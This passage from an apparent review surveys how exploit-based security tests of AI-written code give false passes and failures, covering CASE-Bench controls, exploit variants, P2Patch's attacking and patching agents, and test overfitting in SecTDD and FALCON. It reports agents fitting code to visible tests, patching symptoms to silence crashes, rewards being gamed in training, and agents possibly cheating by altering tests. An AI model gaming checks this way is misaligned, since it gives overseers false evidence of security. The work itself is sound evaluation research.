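Leaving out inconclusive runs is safest when their cause has nothing to do with the program, such as a network failure on the test machine. Yu and colleagues repeat runs that fail for such reasons instead of giving a verdict. They call a program secure only if the attack runs to completion and the harmful effect they defined in advance does not occur. But often the program's own behaviour prevents the attack from finishing. Leaving out those runs removes programs that behave this way from the sample, as happened in Farinha's experiments on BaxBench.

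### Testing the tests

The obvious way to check whether a test works is to run it on programs already known to be vulnerable or secure. CASE-Bench did this more thoroughly than most. Its 145 tasks come from 144 CVEs in 51 open-source projects, in seven programming languages. Each task removes the code that contained the vulnerability, a median of ten lines, and asks a model to write a replacement from a description of what the code does, without telling it that the task concerns security.

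One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library whose GIF reader divided by zero when an image's width was zero. The task is to write code that reads the image's dimensions, and the description does not mention that they may be zero. The functional tests use valid inputs, and the attack is a GIF with zero width.

The researchers started with 236 candidate vulnerabilities and had to drop 92. In 41 cases the old version of the project no longer built, and in 30 the published proof of concept did not reproduce the vulnerability. They ran six checks on the remaining tasks.

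| Check | Required result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Functional tests pass, attack succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| Patched version | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 145 of 145 |
| Independently written secure version | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 143 of 145 |
| Version that denies everything | Functional tests fail | 145 of 145, after changes to six tasks |
| Repeated runs | Same verdicts each time | 145 of 145, after changes to three tasks |
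| Manual audit | Human and automatic verdicts agree | 95.7% agreement |

As in *PATCHEVAL*, the run on the vulnerable version confirms that the attack works. It also shows that code can pass the functional tests without the security fix. The run on the patched version shows that the oracle does not flag code without the flaw.

Tests developed alongside the official patch may accept only programs that resemble it. To check for this, a reviewer wrote an independent secure solution to each task before seeing the official patch, and it passed the tests in all but two tasks. Those two can still be solved, because the official patch passes. Three tasks needed changes because their start-up scripts were unstable, which can make the same program pass one day and fail the next.

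LSCBench's experts, who had rejected the CVE-Factory tests, wrote new ones with the help of an AI agent, Qwen3.8-Max. They required every security test to attack the running program from outside and observe what it does. A test that could not run had to report a failure, because a skipped test would look like a pass. The functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed code, while the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. Of 226 scenarios from CVE-Factory, 215 met these conditions.

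The researchers then added a control for tests that match text. They pasted every line of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which doesn't change how the program behaves. The security tests had to reject this code, which a test that searches for the name of a safe function would have accepted.

Each of the 150 scenarios in LSCBench comes in three sizes, which makes 450 tasks. The model fills in a function, writes whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The researchers deleted compiled copies of the missing code, package caches and the project's version history, because a model could have used any of them to recover the original code instead of writing its own. The five experts also checked every clause of the task descriptions to make sure that the descriptions named the interfaces the tests use and required neither the vulnerable design nor the fix. A second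 expert independently reviewed 30 tasks and agreed with the first on more than 93% of them. Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions and was also one of the six models tested, which could have biased the results, though it scored in the middle of the group.

In both benchmarks, the vulnerable and fixed versions may differ in several ways, so comparing them does not always show which difference stopped the attack. Li and colleagues wrote small secure reference programs, about 900 lines in total, in which they can switch off each security check separately. For example, a DNS resolver should ignore a reply whose identification number does not match its query. The reference program must block such a forged reply when every check is on, and the same attack must succeed when only the number check is off. If the attack still fails with that check off, another check is stopping it, and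 the test cannot show whether a model's program has the number check. All of the suite's security tests met this standard.

### Good programs that fail

Test errors can also make a program look less secure than it is. *PoC-Gym (2026)* examines generated exploits that passed an automatic check at run time but never reached the vulnerable location. One possible cause it considers is that the exploit script simulates the vulnerable behaviour itself. A check that accepted such a script would report a flaw even in a secure program.

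Functional tests cause false failures too, and these lower the joint score. In Patir and colleagues' sample of 15 functional failures, 14 had the wrong form of output and one had a faulty computation. For instance, the models wrapped the answer in an extra layer of JSON or wrote a command-line tool when the test required a service. The task descriptions often did not specify these details. The researchers reviewed 120 failed C++ programs by hand. Of these, 22 failed because the test environment lacked a library, and two failed because of faults in the component that runs the programs.

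Farinha's study shows how this affects security-conscious code. It tested whether models write more secure code when they are given the security requirements first. Farinha wrote a manual of requirements, and software selected the relevant ones for each task based on the task's text, without access to the tests. On the 59 DUALGAUGE tasks, a random third of the benchmark's Python tasks, the share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44% to 78%. The number that passed all functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, which was not statistically significant.

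Farinha also ran BaxBench's 28 scenarios in the FastAPI framework. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each program in a single call. Farinha compared three prompts: the benchmark's ordinary one, the same prompt with the selected requirements, and a reminder, written by BaxBench's creators, that lists the weaknesses the tests check.

| | Ordinary prompt | With requirements | Reminder listing tested weaknesses |
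|---|---|---|---|
| Passed functional tests | 26 | 21 | 27 |
| Joint passes | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Joint passes as a share of working programs | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Security tests not all completed | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The rise from 65% to 86% reflects one more joint pass and five fewer working programs. The ten programs whose security tests did not all finish also make the comparison harder. Among programs that went through every attack, 9 of 23 were exploitable with the ordinary prompt and 3 of 18 with the requirements. Depending on how the unfinished cases would have turned out, the true numbers could be 9 to 14 of 28 with the ordinary prompt and 3 to 13 of 28 with the requirements. These ranges overlap, so the unfinished cases could cancel or reverse the apparent improvement.

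Some of the joint passes also went to programs whose security tests did not all finish, because BaxBench requires only that no attack succeeds. With the requirements, BaxBench counted 18 joint passes, but only 15 programs went through all the attacks without being exploited, so at least three of the joint passes had unfinished security tests. The same calculation gives at least three for the ordinary prompt and at least six for the reminder.

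With the requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had passed with the ordinary prompt. Two of the failures were plain errors: one program rejected every valid expression, and another used a library that was not installed. In the other four, the program was stricter than the tests allowed:

- It refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.
- It required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used one of five.
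- It rejected a request that did not state its content type.
- It rejected a request with a field that the specification did not declare.

The undeclared field appeared in a login service. The specification gives a login request two fields, an email address and a password. The functional test registers two users and then logs them in with the same data, which includes their names. The stricter program refused the extra field and reported that the login had failed, so it failed the functional test. One of the three security tests logs in the same way, so it ended without a result. The version from the ordinary prompt ignored the extra field and got a joint pass.

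It is debatable whether these are false failures. The specification set no minimum password length, so a program that accepts short passwords meets it, while one that rejects them has added a rule that a customer might or might not want. The login service also gave a misleading answer when it treated a badly formed request like a wrong password. On DUALGAUGE, 17 of the 23 programs that newly passed all security tests failed at least one functional test, and Farinha attributes seven of these cases to requirements that conflict with the test. Only one of the seven was supported by a published standard, while the other six followed what Farinha calls defensible practice.

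Farinha retested programs that a coding agent had written for BaxBench in two frameworks, this time with longer passwords, a longer secret and valid card numbers, to see how much the test values mattered. In FastAPI, joint passes for the prompt with the requirements rose from 16 to 20, compared with 17 for the ordinary prompt. In Flask, they rose from 17 to 19, compared with 19. In one scenario, the programs from all the prompts worked with the new values, and the tests then showed that every program stored a secret in readable form, a real vulnerability that the functional failure had hidden.

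Farinha chose these values after seeing the first results, and neither difference is statistically significant. With 28 tasks and one program per task, an experiment has only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points, which is the reminder's effect in BaxBench's published results. One person, who had also written the requirements, judged the cause of each failure. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much security requirements help, but its individual cases are much stronger evidence that functional tests can penalise strict code, because anyone can compare a program with the test it failed and see why.

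### How far the controls reach

A control shows that a test gives the right verdict on one known program. It is better evidence that the test will judge a model's program correctly when the two programs are similar. In CASE-Bench, the model usually writes about ten lines and the rest of the project stays the same, so an attack that worked on the original will probably still reach the new code. LSCBench's largest tasks remove a median of 2,480 lines. A model that rebuilds that much may put the same flaw somewhere the attack does not reach, and the program would pass despite the flaw. BaxBench has no original programs for its tasks, so it had to develop its tests on sample solutions.

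Controls for false failures have a similar limit. CASE-Bench's tests accepted an independent solution in 143 of 145 tasks, so they are unlikely to pass only the official patch. But security experts wrote those solutions, and models may solve the tasks differently, for example by rejecting undeclared fields. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses secure implementations, deliberately weakened ones, repeated runs and human review, but still warns that its tests may reject a safe program that behaves differently from the expected one.

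The manual audit comes closest to measuring errors on models' own code, but its overall agreement rate doesn't show how many of the errors are false passes and how many are false failures. When models saw only the file they had to complete, 12.6% of the programs they wrote for CASE-Bench counted as secure, or 126 in every 1,000. If the audit's 4.3% disagreement rate applied to all the programs written in that setting, 43 verdicts in every 1,000 would be wrong. About a third of the programs counted as secure would be vulnerable if all 43 were false passes, and none would be if all 43 were false failures.

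A test that passes every control still covers only the attack it contains. Yu and colleagues also ran variants of the original attack on 40 of the CASE-Bench tasks, and some programs that had resisted the original were vulnerable to a variant.

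## Other routes to the same flaw

One flaw often permits many attacks. An attacker whose first attempt fails can encode the same text differently or send it to another part of the program. An *exploit variant* is a different attack on the same flaw, and an *attack path* is one route from input that an attacker controls to a harmful effect. A program that passes an exploit test has blocked one attack path, and several research groups have measured how often another path stays open.

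### Attack paths and lines of code

*Attack-path coverage* is the share of the known attacks on a flaw that a program blocks. If b attacks fail and s succeed, it is

b / (b + s).

This score excludes inconclusive runs, so for a single flaw it equals one minus the attack success rate that Li and colleagues used for network software. The score depends on which attacks somebody has collected. A program tested with one attack can only score 0% or 100%.

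Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during a test. A test suite can have complete code coverage and still miss an attack path, because one input may run a line harmlessly while another exploits it. In the exploitable calculator that Qwen wrote for BaxBench, a single line evaluates the user's text. A test that adds two numbers runs that line, and so does an attack that executes a command. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), who audited 39 studies and benchmarks in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, similarly point out that a test can run a statement that a patch changed without checking the behaviour that the change affects.

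### A path check that compared letters

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a fix blocked the reported attack but left a neighbouring one open for more than nine years. The fix was to plexus-utils, a library that tools throughout the Maven build system for Java use to unpack archives, among other things.

To extract each file from an archive, the library joined the file's name to the path of the extraction folder and wrote the file to the resulting path. If the name pointed to the parent folder, the file landed outside the extraction folder, in a place the archive's author had chosen. This form of path traversal is called zip slip.

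In 2016 the developers added a check that worked out where each file would go and rejected it unless its full path started with the full path of the extraction folder. This blocked the reported attack and every attack that climbed further up the folder tree, so a tester who added a dozen such variants would have seen them all fail.

But the check compared the two paths as strings of characters. If the extraction folder is called *target*, the path of a neighbouring folder called *target-old* starts with the same characters, so the check let files through to it. In 2025 the developers replaced the check with one that converts both paths to a standard form and then requires a folder separator after the extraction folder's name. The gap received its own identifier, CVE-2025-67030.

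Both attacks run the same line of the 2016 check and differ only in the result of the comparison, so complete code coverage of the fix would not have revealed the gap. The developers had understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but set its boundary slightly wrong. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same mistake in other projects' official fixes.

### Variants prepared in advance

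Yu and colleagues tested newly written code for gaps of this kind on 40 CASE-Bench tasks, which they sampled by type of weakness. For each task, they wrote three variants of the original attack, for example with the hostile text in another encoding. Of the programs that had resisted the original attack, 7.3% were vulnerable to a variant.

If that share held for the whole benchmark, the percentage of programs counted as secure when models saw only the file they had to complete would fall from 12.6% to about 11.7%. The correction is modest, but it rests on only three variants per task.

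For memory errors, a fuzzer can produce many variants by altering the input that caused the original crash. Shen and colleagues did this for PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks in which AI agents repair C and C++ programs. They kept only the inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not a correctly patched one, which excluded crashes from unrelated bugs. A fuzzer that stays close to the path of the original attack added a median of 33 variants per flaw, compared with 4 for an ordinary fuzzer.

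The three best of the 11 agents blocked the original proof-of-concept exploit in more than 97% of tasks, but blocked all its variants in only 76% to 82%. Across all 11 agents, the averages were 83% and 66%, so about a fifth of the patches that stopped the original exploit failed against at least one variant.

Wang and colleagues found somewhat lower failure rates on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. They compared several repair tools, including Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and Kumushi, their own agent, which is designed to find a flaw's root cause. After a patch passed the original PoC and the project's own tests, they ran a fuzzer for 12 hours to look for variants. Variants still crashed the program for 12% of the patches from Codex, 13% of those from Kumushi and 17% of those from an earlier tool called PatchAgent. Some of these crashes may come from other bugs, because a fuzzer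 that starts from one crash occasionally triggers a different bug.

### Attacking each new patch

A real attacker can study a patch before choosing how to get around it. P2Patch, the repair system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, gives this job to an AI agent. It starts from a description of a known flaw and proceeds as follows:

1. An attacking agent writes an exploit, and the system runs it on the vulnerable program to confirm that it works.
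2. A patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent reads the patch and tries to write a different exploit for the same flaw.
4. If the new exploit works, the patching agent has to block that one too, and the attacking agent tries again, for up to four rounds.

At the end, the system replays all the exploits it has collected and checks that the patch has not broken anything. It also restores any program code that the attacking agent has altered and any exploit that the patching agent has changed or deleted, so that neither agent can succeed by cheating.

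The researchers ran P2Patch on 101 known flaws, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, played both roles. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. A test that only replayed the first exploit would have passed all 41 patches.

The later patches were not much harder to break. The attacking agent broke 15 of the 41 patches it faced in the second round, 8 of 15 in the third and 4 of 8 in the fourth. In those last four runs, the search stopped only because there were no rounds left.

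The system checks that each new exploit works and is not a replay of an earlier command. It does not check that the exploit takes a different route, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs that revealed a new attack path. This hardly matters for judging the patches, since an old attack that works again in a new encoding still does harm.

Three other models found a second exploit in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the model. Each attacked its own patches, so a low share can mean strong patches or weak attacks.

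To measure how good the final patches were, the researchers wrote 324 *held-out* attacks by hand, which the agents never saw. Each flaw had between 1 and 14 of these attacks, all of which worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the official fix.

| How the model repaired the flaw | Average share of held-out attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| One attempt, from the description alone | 78.1% |
| With one working exploit to block | 80.9% |
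| With repeated attacks on the patch | 84.7% |

These are averages over flaws, so a flaw with one held-out attack counts as much as a flaw with 14. Pooling all 324 attacks gives 71.0% for the single attempt and 78.1% for the full procedure. The pooled figures are lower because the patches did worse on flaws with many held-out attacks. Patches from the single attempt blocked every held-out attack for 65 flaws, compared with 76 for the full procedure. The full procedure cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt.

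The attacking agent broke 41 patches, but the repeated attacks raised the measured coverage for only 10 flaws and lowered it for none. There were about three held-out attacks per flaw, so they probably didn't cover many of the gaps that the agent found.

The attacking agent found no second exploit for a zip slip flaw in Hutool, another Java library. But the final patch blocked only one of the five held-out attacks, because the patching agent had repaired only the path that the first exploit used. A patch written in a single attempt, without any exploit to work from, had blocked four of the five. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore describe a run that ends without a new exploit as a limited search that found nothing.

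They also ran the held-out attacks on patches from other repair tools. One of these, LoopRepair, accepts a patch if the input that caused the original crash no longer crashes the program. Of 29 patches it accepted, 10 blocked every held-out attack, 6 blocked some and 13 blocked none. Of 28 patches from another tool, San2Patch, 17 blocked every attack and 4 blocked none.

### Attacks blocked by coincidence

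A program can block an attack and still have the flaw that the attack exploits. Suppose a server refuses any text longer than 100 characters and the exploit test sends 120. The limit blocks the attack by coincidence, and a shorter version would work. The test result is not inconclusive, because the attack ran as intended and did no harm.

Such cases are easier to recognise in patches, where the cause of the flaw is known. One example is CVE-2022-1276, the memory error in mruby. Its compiler translates Ruby code into simple instructions, and its interpreter executes them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of call, it applied the wrong limit and left them unpacked. The interpreter then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

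The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler. Shen and colleagues examined an AI agent's patch that left the compiler unchanged and instead made the interpreter check, at the point of the crash, that the value is an array. This stopped the original PoC, but the check protects only one of several routines that read arguments, and a similar call through another routine still causes an invalid read. If the value happens to be an array, the check passes and the program silently continues with the wrong arguments.

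Agents often write patches like this. A sanitizer report lists the functions that were active when the program crashed (the crash stack), and an agent can silence the crash by editing one of them. In SEC-bench, an older benchmark, the developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the crash stack. For those flaws, 64% of Codex's patches still edited a function on the crash stack, and they passed the PoC.

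Shen and colleagues built PatchBench only from flaws whose proper fix lies outside the crash stack. For these flaws, Codex produced 81 patches that blocked the original PoC but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it added a narrow guard near the crash. In one patch for rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where the array overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays.

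Variants of an attack expose a coincidence only if at least one avoids whatever stopped the original. On the server with the length limit, ten more attacks of 120 characters would all fail for the same reason.

### How often passing patches are wrong

Some open routes are visible only to a person who reads the patch. Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students with experience in vulnerability research to read patches from two agents, Kumushi and Codex, both running on GPT-5.2. The agents had done almost equally well in testing. Of 178 flaws, Kumushi had patched 152 and Codex 153 in a way that survived the PoC, the project's tests and 12 hours of fuzzing.

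Three raters examined each of these 305 patches without knowing which agent had written it. They first worked out the cause of the flaw for themselves, then decided whether the patch repaired the cause or only suppressed the symptom. By majority vote, they classed 57 patches as symptom fixes, 34 from Codex and 23 from Kumushi. That difference alone was not statistically significant.

The raters also compared the two patches directly for the 144 flaws that both agents patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

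This preference reflects more than security. When both patches repaired the cause, the raters chose the more precise one and penalized unrelated changes. Their agreement on the winner was moderate. Kumushi's instructions, unlike Codex's, also included advice on writing a good fix.

A symptom fix may or may not leave the flaw exploitable. In libxml2, an XML library, the parser could move its reading position to before the start of its buffer. Kumushi and Codex both edited the code where this happened. Kumushi always limited the movement, while Codex added a check that works only once the parser has recorded that it has stopped. Wang and colleagues argue that an input could reach this code before then, but 12 hours of fuzzing had not produced such an input. Other symptom fixes looked more like blocking by coincidence. Eight hid a bad value but left the code that produced it in place, and three,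 all from Codex, blocked only the particular trigger.

Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for Python in *Vul4Py*. They gave 100 known flaws from 60 projects to six repair tools, three of which were agents that could run the program and revise their work. The tools produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test, and 104 of these also passed the project's functional tests. Two of the researchers compared the 104 patches with the developers' fixes and judged 98 equivalent in behaviour. The other six left out conditions that the developers had handled but the tests did not check.

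Published estimates of how often passing code is wrong therefore range from about 6% to 41%.

| Study | Code | Tests already passed | Counted as wrong if | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Python patches | Exploit and functional tests | it was not equivalent to the developers' fix | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | C/C++ patches by two agents | PoC, variants and checks of normal behaviour | reviewers found the cause partly unrepaired | 7% |
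| Yu and colleagues | New code in seven languages | One exploit | a prepared variant worked | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | C/C++ patches | PoC and project tests | a variant from a fuzzer caused a crash | 12–17% |
| Wang and colleagues | C/C++ patches | PoC, project tests and 12 hours of fuzzing | raters called it a symptom fix | 19% |
| Shen and colleagues | C/C++ patches | PoC | a variant from a fuzzer caused a crash | 21% |
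| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Java and C/C++ patches | One exploit | an agent found another working exploit | 41% |

Iranmanesh and colleagues also cite PVBench, another 2026 benchmark, as evidence that exploit replay and functional tests together can overestimate how often repairs succeed.

Wu and colleagues chose not to average rates of this kind in their audit of patch-correctness studies, because each rate comes from a different set of patches judged by different rules. The highest rate in the table comes from the only study in which the attacker could read each patch first. The lowest comes from a study that defined "correct" as equivalent to an existing fix.

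The Python study and the study of Kumushi and Codex can be compared more closely, since both include patches that had passed an exploit test and functional tests. In the Python study, 6% of such patches were wrong. Kumushi and Codex together produced 349 such patches, and the raters eventually judged that 248 of them repaired the root cause. If all the patches that failed during fuzzing were also wrong, 29% of the 349 were wrong.

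Part of this difference probably comes from the help the tools received. Bui and colleagues told every tool which files and lines the developers had changed, so the tools did not have to find the cause of the flaw, a step where many C and C++ patches go wrong. The researchers also instructed the agents to pass the same tests that were later used to evaluate them.

Selection probably matters too. In the Python study, only about one in six attempts passed both tests, compared with 98% of the attempts by Kumushi and Codex. The Python patches that passed are therefore likely to be fixes for the easier flaws, while those from Kumushi and Codex also cover nearly all the hard ones.

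After a single repair attempt, patches blocked an average of 86% of the held-out attacks on P2Patch's flaws in C and C++ projects, but only 73% in Java projects. This suggests that flaws in C and C++ are not harder to repair completely than flaws in Java.

The type of flaw may explain this better than the language. The C and C++ flaws are mostly memory errors, and one bounds check in the right place can stop every input that makes the program read or write too far. Many of the Java flaws involve hostile text or file names, which an attacker can write in many ways. The researchers held out 14 attacks on a code-injection flaw in Spring Boot Admin, a tool for managing Java applications. The patch from the single attempt blocked none of them, and the patch that went through repeated attacks blocked half. The Java flaws also had more held-out attacks on average, which gave their patches more chances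 to fail.

Some patches fail because they break the program. In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues also required a patched program to give the same results as the reference fix on harmless inputs and to pass the project's tests. On average, the agent blocked the original PoC in 83% of tasks but met all the requirements in only 45%. About half of that gap comes from patches that blocked every variant but changed the program's normal behaviour.

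The choice of tests also affects which agent looks best. In OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, GPT-5 blocked the original PoC in 96% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 78%. Under the full set of checks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5, at 44% versus 42%.

### Official fixes that leave a route open

Researchers often use the developers' own fix to decide whether another patch is correct. Under Vul4Py's definition, a model that reproduced the 2016 fix to plexus-utils would have received full credit. A stricter patch that also protected the neighbouring folder would have behaved differently from the official one.

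Iranmanesh and colleagues kept a separate set of attacks for this reason. For 40 of their 101 flaws, they found attacks that worked both on the vulnerable version and after the official fix, 66 in total. Patches from a single repair attempt blocked an average of 42.1% of these attacks per flaw, and repeated attack raised the average to 62.5%. So the models' patches were sometimes stronger than the official ones, which a comparison with the official fix could not have shown.

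Other studies address this problem by inspecting the fixes. Shen and colleagues examined the developers' patch for each candidate task in PatchBench. They dropped tasks whose patches did not address the cause of the flaw and removed unrelated changes from the remaining patches. Wang and colleagues let their raters consult the official fix but did not treat it as the right answer. Both approaches depend on people recognising the cause of a flaw, and they can miss a route to it just as the original developers did.

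An attack that still works after an official fix might also involve behaviour that the developers never meant to prevent. To test this, Iranmanesh and colleagues checked the projects' later history. They excluded gaps whose status they could not settle and gaps that had never appeared in a release, leaving 23 gaps in 19 projects. Developers later closed 14 of the 23 gaps, typically about two years after the first fix. In 12 of those cases, the same defect was named in the change or the accompanying bug report.

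The other nine were still open in August 2026, one and a half to ten years after the fixes that should have closed them. The researchers reported all nine to the projects. Several of these attacks call a library function or a command-line tool directly. Each case needs its own check of whether an outsider could reach the same code in a deployed product.

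## Code written or revised against the tests

Many systems that repair vulnerabilities give a model a working exploit, let it change the program until the exploit fails, and then count that failure as evidence that the patch is correct. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the *oracle-reuse problem*, and to avoid it, they scored P2Patch's patches on held-out attacks.

New code has the same problem if the model reads the tests before writing the program, or is given the test failures and tries again. The problem also arises when a developer generates several programs and keeps the one with the best test results.

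### Why reuse weakens a pass

Passing exploit tests is good evidence that a program is secure only if a vulnerable program would probably have failed them. A model that can revise its program until the tests pass may repair the flaw, or it may change just enough to stop the attacks in the suite and leave the program vulnerable to others.

In the earlier batch of 100 programs, 50 were vulnerable and the stronger tests caught 45 of them. Suppose a model revises those 45 until they pass, properly repairing 30 but blocking only the tested attacks in the other 15.

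| | Tests only judge | Tests also guide revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass | 55 | 100 |
| Secure programs | 50 | 80 |
| Vulnerable programs that pass | 5 | 20 |
| Vulnerable share of all passes | 9% | 20% |

The revision made the code better and the pass less reliable. In general, let v again be the vulnerable share of all programs and d the tests' detection rate, and let g be the share of caught programs that the model properly repairs. If all the others end up passing too, then

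vulnerable share of passes = v(1 − dg).

If none of the repairs is genuine, g is zero and the share is v, the same as before any testing. A better test suite doesn't help in that case. The developer needs a held-out test, one that was not used to write or revise the code.

### Visible and hidden tests

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (August 2026) measures this effect with a system called SecTDD. It uses 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks (CWEval, SALLM and CodeGuard+), which cover 16 weakness classes. For each task, the researchers split both the functional and the security tests into visible and hidden sets.

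The tests were split into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour, because a random split could have put nearly identical tests in both. A hidden test might check the same security property as a visible one, but with another encoding, deeper nesting or a value at the edge of the permitted range.

Five models took part, four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though not every model attempted every benchmark. With five repetitions per task and several ways of using the tests, this came to 2,705 runs. The main comparison has four conditions:

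- The model receives only the task description.
- The model receives the description and all the visible tests before it writes anything.
- The model writes a program from the description, then receives the raw output of any visible tests that failed and can revise the program twice.
- The model does the same, but receives a structured report of at most two failures per round, with security failures first.

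Both feedback conditions start from the exact programs the models wrote from the description alone, so any change comes from the revision. The hidden tests run once, after the model has finished.

The paper's measure is the *test-feedback overfitting rate* (TFOR). If V is the set of programs that pass all visible tests and H is the set that pass all hidden tests, then

TFOR = (number of programs in V but not in H) / (number of programs in V).

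| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test | TFOR | Passed both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% | 201 |
| All visible tests in advance | 389 | 73 | 18.8% | 316 |
| Raw output of failed tests | 360 | 49 | 13.6% | 311 |
| Structured reports of failures | 360 | 50 | 13.9% | 310 |

Each row covers 465 programs. A program that passed the visible tests was about three times as likely to fail a hidden test if the model had read the visible tests first.

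The figures of about 14% for feedback include programs that were never revised, so they understate how often revised programs failed a hidden test. Of the 360 programs, 213 had passed at the first attempt, and 12 of those (6%) failed a hidden test. The other 147 passed only after revision, and with structured reports, 38 of them (26%) failed a hidden test.

Reuse may not explain all of this. The 147 programs probably include more of the difficult tasks, because they come from attempts that the model got wrong at first. The same applies to the programs that passed only because the model had seen the tests. TFOR measures how far to trust a visible pass in each condition, but it does not separate the effect of reuse from the effect of task difficulty.

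### The gains from showing tests

When models saw all the visible tests in advance, the share of programs that passed every hidden functional and security test still rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of benchmark and model. The share rose in seven of the nine, most for Qwen3-32B on CWEval, from 22.2% to 73.3%.

It fell in the other two, from 89.1% to 81.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on CodeGuard+ and from 45.5% to 41.8% for the smallest Qwen model on SALLM. More of the Qwen model's programs worked, but the share that passed the hidden security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. The paper suggests that tests can make a model focus more on particular values and less on the written requirements.

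Feedback also helped. After revision with structured reports, 80 programs that had failed a hidden test passed them all, and none that had passed them all went on to fail one. But eight programs that had worked but were insecure stopped working. With raw output, 83 programs went from failing a hidden test to passing them all, and three did the reverse. The format of the feedback made little difference. When the two kinds were compared program by program, each did better six times and the other 453 comparisons were ties.

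These results are weaker evidence than 2,705 independent runs would be. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so the statistical tests treat the 31 tasks as the sample. No difference between the methods was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.125. The researchers had also used the nine CWEval tasks while developing SecTDD. All the tasks are single functions or small components. TFOR also depends on how demanding the hidden tests are relative to the visible ones.

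### Flaws that feedback cannot reach

Feedback identifies the tests that a model's program failed. If no visible test exposes a flaw, the feedback doesn't prompt the model to revise the program.

In one condition on CodeGuard+, DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw all the visible tests in advance and could then receive structured reports of any failures. All 55 of its programs passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so it received no reports, and raising the limit from two revisions to twenty would have made no difference. Five of the programs still failed a hidden test.

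Feedback also had little chance to help on CodeGuard+ when the models started from the description alone. Only 21 of 110 programs failed a visible test, and the revisions repaired four. An earlier trial on three CodeGuard+ tasks showed large gains, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because they gave the models something to repair. They left the trial out of their main results.

More varied tests would expose more flaws. P2Patch does something similar by having an attacking agent write a new exploit for each patch. But once a model has revised its code against a new test, judging the result requires another test that the model hasn't used.

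Another possible remedy is to hide the details that let a model fit its code to the tests, but those details also help it find the bug. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) tried this on ordinary bug fixes. The researchers took 220 fixes that had failed model-generated tests and let a model revise them against those tests. Only 22 of the revised fixes passed, and 14 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model was told only whether its code had passed, fewer fixes passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too.

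### Progress that held-out tests do not confirm

Feedback can also come from sources other than tests that people wrote in advance. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares four automatic sources of security feedback. One is the paper's own system, FALCON, in which a language model writes attacks on the program without stating what the correct result would be. A separate verifier then examines the record of each attack for signs of harm, using fixed rules where it can and a language model for unclear cases.

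GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds with each kind of feedback. CWEval's own tests stayed hidden throughout.

| Source of feedback | Change in share of programs it judged secure | Change in share passing CWEval's functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
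| Language model that reads the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Language model that writes attacks and expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

Every source of feedback led to more secure code by its own measure, but the held-out tests showed no improvement for the two in the bottom rows. The decline of 1.7 points is only two programs, so those attacks probably did not make the code less secure. Still, a developer who relied on their verdicts would have wrongly believed that the code was steadily improving. Most of FALCON's gain was real, though its own verdicts overstated it.

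Training can produce the same divergence. Le and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward for each program came from functional tests and half from a measure of security. When that measure was a static analyser or a learned security score, the reward kept rising while performance on held-out tests eventually fell. With FALCON as the measure, 49.3% of programs passed the held-out tests, compared with 38.8% for the analyser and 29.5% for the learned score. Le and colleagues warn that repeated training on one fixed set of FALCON's attacks could still lead a model to specialise in blocking them.

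### Deliberate and accidental fitting

When a program passes visible tests but fails hidden ones, the model that wrote it has sometimes cheated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists fitting code to visible tests as a known behaviour of coding agents, separate from tampering with the tests. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that this pattern of results is not enough to show that a model exploited the tests, because the model may simply have failed to solve the harder cases.

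In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked at how often each happens in large programming projects. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification requires. The tests are functional, so they show how agents treat tests in general but do not directly measure security.

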